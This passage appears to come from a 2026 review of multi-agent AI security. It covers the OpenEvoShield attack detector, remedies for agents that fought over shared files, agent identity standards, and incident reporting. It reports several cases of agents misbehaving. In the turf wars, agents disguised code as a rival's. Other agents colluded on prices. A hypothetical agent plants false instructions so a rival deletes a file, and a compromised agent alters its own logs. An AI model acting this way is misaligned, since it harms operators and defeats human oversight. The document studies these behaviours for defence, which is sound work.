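OpenEvoShield detected 61.8% of these new attacks. A simpler detector that also kept learning caught 19.3%, and INFA-GUARD, a detector trained only on the first 30 rounds, caught 3.1%. In one set of tests, an attacking agent tried to lead the group to wrong answers to common-sense questions. In the last phase, the attack succeeded 73.8% of the time with no defence, 62.5% with INFA-GUARD and 28.5% with OpenEvoShield.

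OpenEvoShield wrongly flagged 4.8% of honest agents in that phase. If the errors are independent, a group of five honest agents has about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm per round. Excluding an agent after each false alarm would seriously disrupt a long task.

The slow updates may matter less than the design suggests. OpenEvoShield stores the centre of normal behaviour as a point $\mu$ and moves it towards the latest round's behaviour $z$:

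$$\mu_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{t-1} + \alpha z_t.$$

With the published setting of $\alpha = 0.0001$, the centre moves only about 1% of the way to a new pattern in 100 rounds. Yet removing the module that updates the centre raised false alarms from 4.8% to 14.5%. That module also contains a small language model that checks whether messages look normal, which may account for most of the difference.

The greatest obstacle to using OpenEvoShield is that its attack detectors learn from correct labels. After each round of the test, they could compare their verdicts with who was actually attacking. A company under attack usually doesn't know who the attackers are, and might find out only weeks later.

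The attackers also didn't adapt to the detector. New attacks arrived on a schedule set in advance, which is a tougher test than a fixed collection of attacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who know how the detector works.

Some details of the paper also give reason for caution. Two rival defences appear to do worse than no defence in the first phase, probably because their figures come from a different study. The paper's reporting checklist describes another system, PropGuard, so readers can't tell from it whether the OpenEvoShield results come from repeated runs.

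### Rules for agents that share work

Signatures and monitors are designed to keep out attackers, but the agents in the turf war were legitimate and had permission to do most of what they did. Verified identities could have exposed the agents that disguised their code as a rival's, though they wouldn't have resolved the incompatible orders the agents were given.

Separate workspaces help when agents don't need to share anything. They would probably have prevented the fight among the Mythos 5 agents, which a fault had started in the same folder. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which is voluntary US guidance, recommends single-use infrastructure and limiting agents to intended communication channels. But in the turf war, each of the three agents already had its own machine, and they fought over a fourth that all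 of them had to change.

Separation works better when agents can divide up a job. Anthropic gave 45 agents their own machines and a shared forum, and asked them to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working alone found 21 using 6.5 million. However, the group could search more widely, and in the code that both searched, the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. The experiment shows that agents can share a forum productively, but one agent's mistake did little damage to another's work, so the agents had little reason for conflict.

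Declared ownership means that each file or system has one agent responsible for it, and other agents must ask before changing it. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, some models avoided clashes by keeping to their own files, but nobody had assigned them those files, so this is only indirect evidence for declared ownership. Assigning roles, or putting one agent in charge as chief executive, made little difference. But assigning roles doesn't enforce ownership, so software that blocks agents from changing each other's files would give a clearer test.

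A shared forum lets agents discover that their orders conflict. Anthropic suggests one as a possible remedy for agents that flood a shared job queue, and notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate. The older models in the game experiment had a forum and still abandoned much of their work. In another experiment, agents could talk to each other while playing repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. They still all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. Communication can also help agents collude, as it did when some agents agreed on minimum prices.

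Giving agents a way to ask a human is the most promising remedy for incompatible orders, because only the people who gave the orders can decide which to drop. Some agents in the turf war asked for a human without being told to, usually after the damage had begun. A clear instruction to stop and ask at the first sign of a conflict might make them ask earlier. The turf war compared models rather than remedies, so it doesn't show whether this rule or the others would work. Running the same scenario with and without each rule would be a fairly simple way to test them.

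### Standards for agent identity

NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Shapira and colleagues note that its priorities include agents' identity, authorisation and security. In the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

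The proposal covers provenance for users' prompts and data sources, and the standards under consideration include MCP and OAuth. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project is not aimed at external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may be. The project therefore leaves out customers' and suppliers' agents that a company has no reason to trust, for which verified identity would be especially useful. Starting inside one company is still sensible, because the same organisation can issue every credential and enforce every rule.

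NIST later wrote that many of the problems with agent identity are the same ones that have troubled identity management for decades. Companies can therefore reuse solutions they already have. The OpenID Foundation (2026) was more cautious, warning NIST in its comments that agents need detailed responses from identity systems that are still maturing. The Coalition for Secure AI published further guidance in March, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), and NIST published a post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October.

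It is unclear how well existing guidance covers groups of agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats, and OWASP's work on agents ranked first with 65.3% coverage. The paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of any category of threats. Both results can't be true if "coverage" means the share of threats covered, so the 65.3% may instead be an average score as a share of the maximum. AI generated the original list of threats and an expert reviewed it, so the list is more useful as a set of questions than as a measure of risk.

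### Reporting incidents

In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to notify the government and share information publicly after a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. The agencies count actions caused by an attacker's prompt injection as instructed, so they don't treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

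Under this distinction, two actions in the same event could be classified differently. Suppose an agent decides by itself to plant false instructions for a rival, and the rival obeys by deleting a file. The first agent's action is uninstructed and could be a control incident, while the rival's is instructed because the instructions came from an adversarial source. An operator that investigates only the rival might see an ordinary prompt injection and never look for the agent that wrote it.

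Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, propose what a report on an attacked agent should contain. Two of them edited contributions from 23 experts into a list of 17 elements. Besides the agent's messages, reasoning and tool use, a report would cover:

- what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and where outside data came from
- how much freedom it had by design and how much it used
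- the identity it acted under and the full chain of delegation
- which agents the system was supposed to use, which ones it did use and every message between them

Comparing a system's design with its actual behaviour is useful because an orchestrator chooses agents as it runs, so the combination that caused an incident may never have been tested. A record of the agents' memory could also help a company avoid retraining a sound model when the real fault is a poisoned document.

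Even a complete report may cover only one side of an attack. The projects that hackerbot-claw attacked could record what their own agents read, but they couldn't see the attacker's logs. If a chain of delegation ends at an anonymous account, readers can't tell from it whether a person or an agent wrote the text those agents read. Reports would reveal more when one company runs both agents, as in the turf wars.

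European law requires less detail. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it doesn't specify records of tool calls, memory changes or delegation, and that a slow attack may be discovered only after the logs have been deleted. The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents only if they cause harm, so a company that stops a compromised agent before it does any harm doesn't have to report it, even though other companies could learn a lot from the case.

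Extensive records are risky because they may contain personal data, trade secrets or login tokens, and an attacker might cause an incident just to force a company to disclose them. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish between the evidence a company keeps and the part it publishes. They point to European aviation, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with rules for removing names and not punishing the people who report.

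A compromised agent may also alter its own logs. Keeping the logs where the agent can't change them prevents this, but an attacker who knows what a report contains can still design an attack that leaves no trace in it. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how to ensure that reports are complete, and they present their list of 17 elements as preliminary. They haven't tested whether investigators who have all 17 reach the right conclusion more often.
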